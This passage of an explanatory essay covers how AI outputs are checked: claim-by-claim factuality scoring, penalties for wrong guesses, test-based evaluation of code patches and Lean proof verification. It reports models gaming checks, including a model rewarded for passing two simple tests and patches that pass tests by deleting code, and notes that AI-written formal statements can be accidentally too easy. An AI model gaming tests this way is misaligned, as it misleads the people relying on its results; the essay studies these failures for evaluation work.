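A biography or a report contains many claims, so a single reference answer isn't enough to check it. Evaluators can split the text into separate claims and look for evidence for each. Two well-known methods do this. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which uses Google searches.

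Suppose a chatbot writes, "Alexander Fleming, a Scottish scientist, discovered penicillin in London in 1929 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1945." A language model first splits this into claims and rewrites each to make sense alone, here by replacing "it" with "the discovery of penicillin". The model then looks for evidence and gives a verdict.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming was a Scottish scientist | Supported |
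| Fleming discovered penicillin | Supported |
| Fleming made the discovery in London | Supported |
| Fleming made the discovery in 1929 | Not supported: it was 1928 |
| Fleming shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of penicillin in 1945 | Supported |

**factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%**

The date is a plausible error because Fleming published the discovery in 1929. A reader who knows the story may miss it, since the rest of the sentence is right. A checker who treats the date as a separate claim has to find a source for it. When people checked biographies written by ChatGPT this way in 2023, Wikipedia supported only 58% of the claims.

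SAFE's verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. This is encouraging for the method, but it also means the human verdicts were a poor standard to measure it against.

In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?", 2025), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested this kind of method by planting errors. They had a language model write five versions of the paragraph-long answers to 100 questions. The first version was a faithful paraphrase. The other four contained progressively more false details, which they told the model to make plausible. In one answer, about American independence, the errors included a wrong year for the Declaration and Spanish rule instead of British.

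A good measure of accuracy should fall steadily from the first version to the last. The researchers checked for this with a correlation, where −1 means a perfectly straight decline.

| Method | Correlation with the level of error |
|---|---|
| Six AI judges, each giving an overall score | −0.62 to −0.74 |
| Claim by claim, with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 |
| Claim by claim, with Llama 3.3 or Gemma 3 and a separate program to compare claims | −0.83 and −0.82 |

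Llama 3.3 appears in both groups, so it offers the most useful comparison. It was more useful when it had the narrower job of splitting answers into claims for the other program to compare, scoring −0.83, than when it judged whole answers, scoring −0.74.

The test suited the claim-by-claim methods, though. Each version differed from the last in several separate details, which is what these methods count. Some of the errors were also not very plausible, such as a Fourth of July holiday that celebrates an event on 5 August. And the methods compared each answer with the original correct one, not with outside sources, so the study doesn't show how well they would work when the checker has to find the evidence.

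Counting claims usually gives each one the same weight. The question about independence asked whom the United States had won it from, so changing British rule to Spanish rule gets the main point wrong, but it counts the same as a wrong date. Checking claims separately can also miss an error in how they fit together. A biography that mixes up two people with the same name could consist entirely of supported claims.

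A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support may still be true, since Wikipedia leaves out most facts about most people. A chatbot can also get a perfect precision score by making one easily supported claim, so SAFE's developers combine precision with a measure of how many supported claims an answer contains, up to the number a user might want.

### Charging for wrong guesses

The checks so far find errors after a model has made them, but a scoring rule can discourage errors in the first place. On most tests, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Wei and colleagues suggested taking points off for wrong answers on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, an approach they call an "open rubric". Students in an exam usually know whether they will lose marks for a wrong answer, and a model can't adjust its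 guessing to a penalty that isn't stated.

The evaluator chooses a threshold, t, for how confident a model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs:

**penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)**

With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average:

**average score = p − (1 − p) × penalty**

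The expected score from guessing is above zero only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the model must be more than 75% likely to be right.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance | Average score for a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
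| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues tested whether such a rule would encourage developers to reduce errors. As a simple precaution, they had models answer each question twice and reply "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four leading models they tried. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about rankings would leave the precaution out. When the question included a stated one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the precaution raised all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

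Telling models whether to guess when unsure can also make accuracy a fairer comparison. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini scored lower than o4-mini (16.0% versus 20.6%) because it often declined to answer. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

The models followed the stricter rules poorly. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four leading models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

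A penalty works only on errors that the model has some reason to doubt. If it has learned a popular misconception, it may confidently give the same wrong answer twice. The evaluator also needs a correct answer key to know which answers to penalise. Kalai and colleagues concede that chatbot users seldom state how sure they want the answer to be.

Without such instructions, current models differ enormously in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The first figure below comes from its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others from its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*

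| Model | Guessed when it didn't have the right answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These figures show how often a model guessed on the questions it didn't get right. A model that got 80% of the questions right and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong about 12% of the time. The figures suggest that developers can change how often models guess. The figure for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro was about 95%, but that was on SimpleQA, so the drop to 11% and 4% isn't an exact measure of progress.

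### Running the code

Evaluators can check a computer program more directly, by running it. Researchers who study automatic program repair call a patch (a change meant to fix a fault) "plausible" if the program then passes all its tests. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, which depends only on a reader's first impression, but a plausible patch may still be wrong.

Suppose a calendar program gives February 28 days every year, and the tests expect 28 days in 2023 and 29 in 2024. A patch that adds a day whenever the year is divisible by four will pass. But it will wrongly give February 2100 a 29th day, because a century year is a leap year only if divisible by 400.

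The term goes back to Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), who separated plausible patches from correct ones in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They re-examined the published results of three repair programs. Most of the reported patches were not plausible even in this sense, because faulty test scripts had wrongly accepted them. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of the program. Removing a feature that crashes stops the crash, and the tests may still pass without the feature. The researchers then built a repair program that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the other three.

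Language models now write far better patches, but evaluators still rely on tests. SWE-bench gives models real faults that users have reported in open-source software. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) audited patches from three leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't run all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches it had counted as correct failed the developers' full set.

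The researchers also generated new tests to find where a model's patch made the program behave differently from the developers' own patch. They found such differences in 29.6% of the plausible patches. A difference may be harmless, since a fault can have more than one acceptable fix. On inspection, they judged 28.6% of the differing patches to be certainly wrong. They estimated that these weaknesses had raised the systems' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

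Tests can also be too strict. In 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its best models, partly because some tests rejected programs that worked. A test suite is in effect another answer key, and the people who write it can leave things out or require the wrong thing.

More tests help, but no finite set covers every input. Training a model to pass a particular set of tests makes the problem worse, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two simple tests.

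### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once if it is correct, but a wrong proof can be very convincing. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI developers a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten problems from the mathematicians' own research with unpublished solutions. Chandra and colleagues point out that a program could grade the final answers in their own test, but people had to assess the First Proof solutions.

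OpenAI at first believed that its model's proof for the second problem was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind reported that its system, Aletheia, had solved six of the ten problems according to most of the experts consulted, though they disagreed about the eighth. These were specialists reading carefully, with plenty of motivation to find mistakes, and an ordinary reader would have had little chance of finding them.

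When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on anyone finding the proof convincing. A sentence such as "the remaining case is similar" can hide a gap in an ordinary proof, but in Lean the check fails unless somebody supplies the remaining case.

Checking a proof in Lean can establish that it is correct even when it is too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also reported checks that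 confirmed it, along with a version of only 76,000 lines that appeared five days after the first. In the First Proof challenge, by contrast, experts had to discuss a single proof to settle whether it was right.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. It can't tell whether that statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis describes all the other places where it does:

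**if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½**

Suppose that someone stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean added a condition by mistake, so that the statement covered only values of s whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function is never zero there, so the statement would be true only because it applied to no zeros. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and the file might still be called "Riemann hypothesis".

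Readers also have to check the definitions, including that of ζ. Some of Lean's conventions are surprising. For example, its standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement can cover cases that its author meant to exclude. Finally, readers need to confirm that the proof uses only accepted axioms, which they can do by having Lean list the axioms it depends on.

Checking that a formal statement says what it should is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes a few lines, mathematicians have known exactly what it should say for more than a century, and many people have looked at the definitions. A new theorem in a specialised field may have only a handful of qualified readers, so an error in its formal statement is more likely to go unnoticed. The risk is greater still if an AI writes both the statement and the proof, because it is most likely to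 succeed in proving a version that is accidentally too easy. Every line of the proof would then be correct, but a reader who merely found the formal statement plausible could miss the error in it.

Formal proof works only for questions that people can state exactly. It can show that a program always follows a written rule for leap years, but not that the rule matches the calendar people use.
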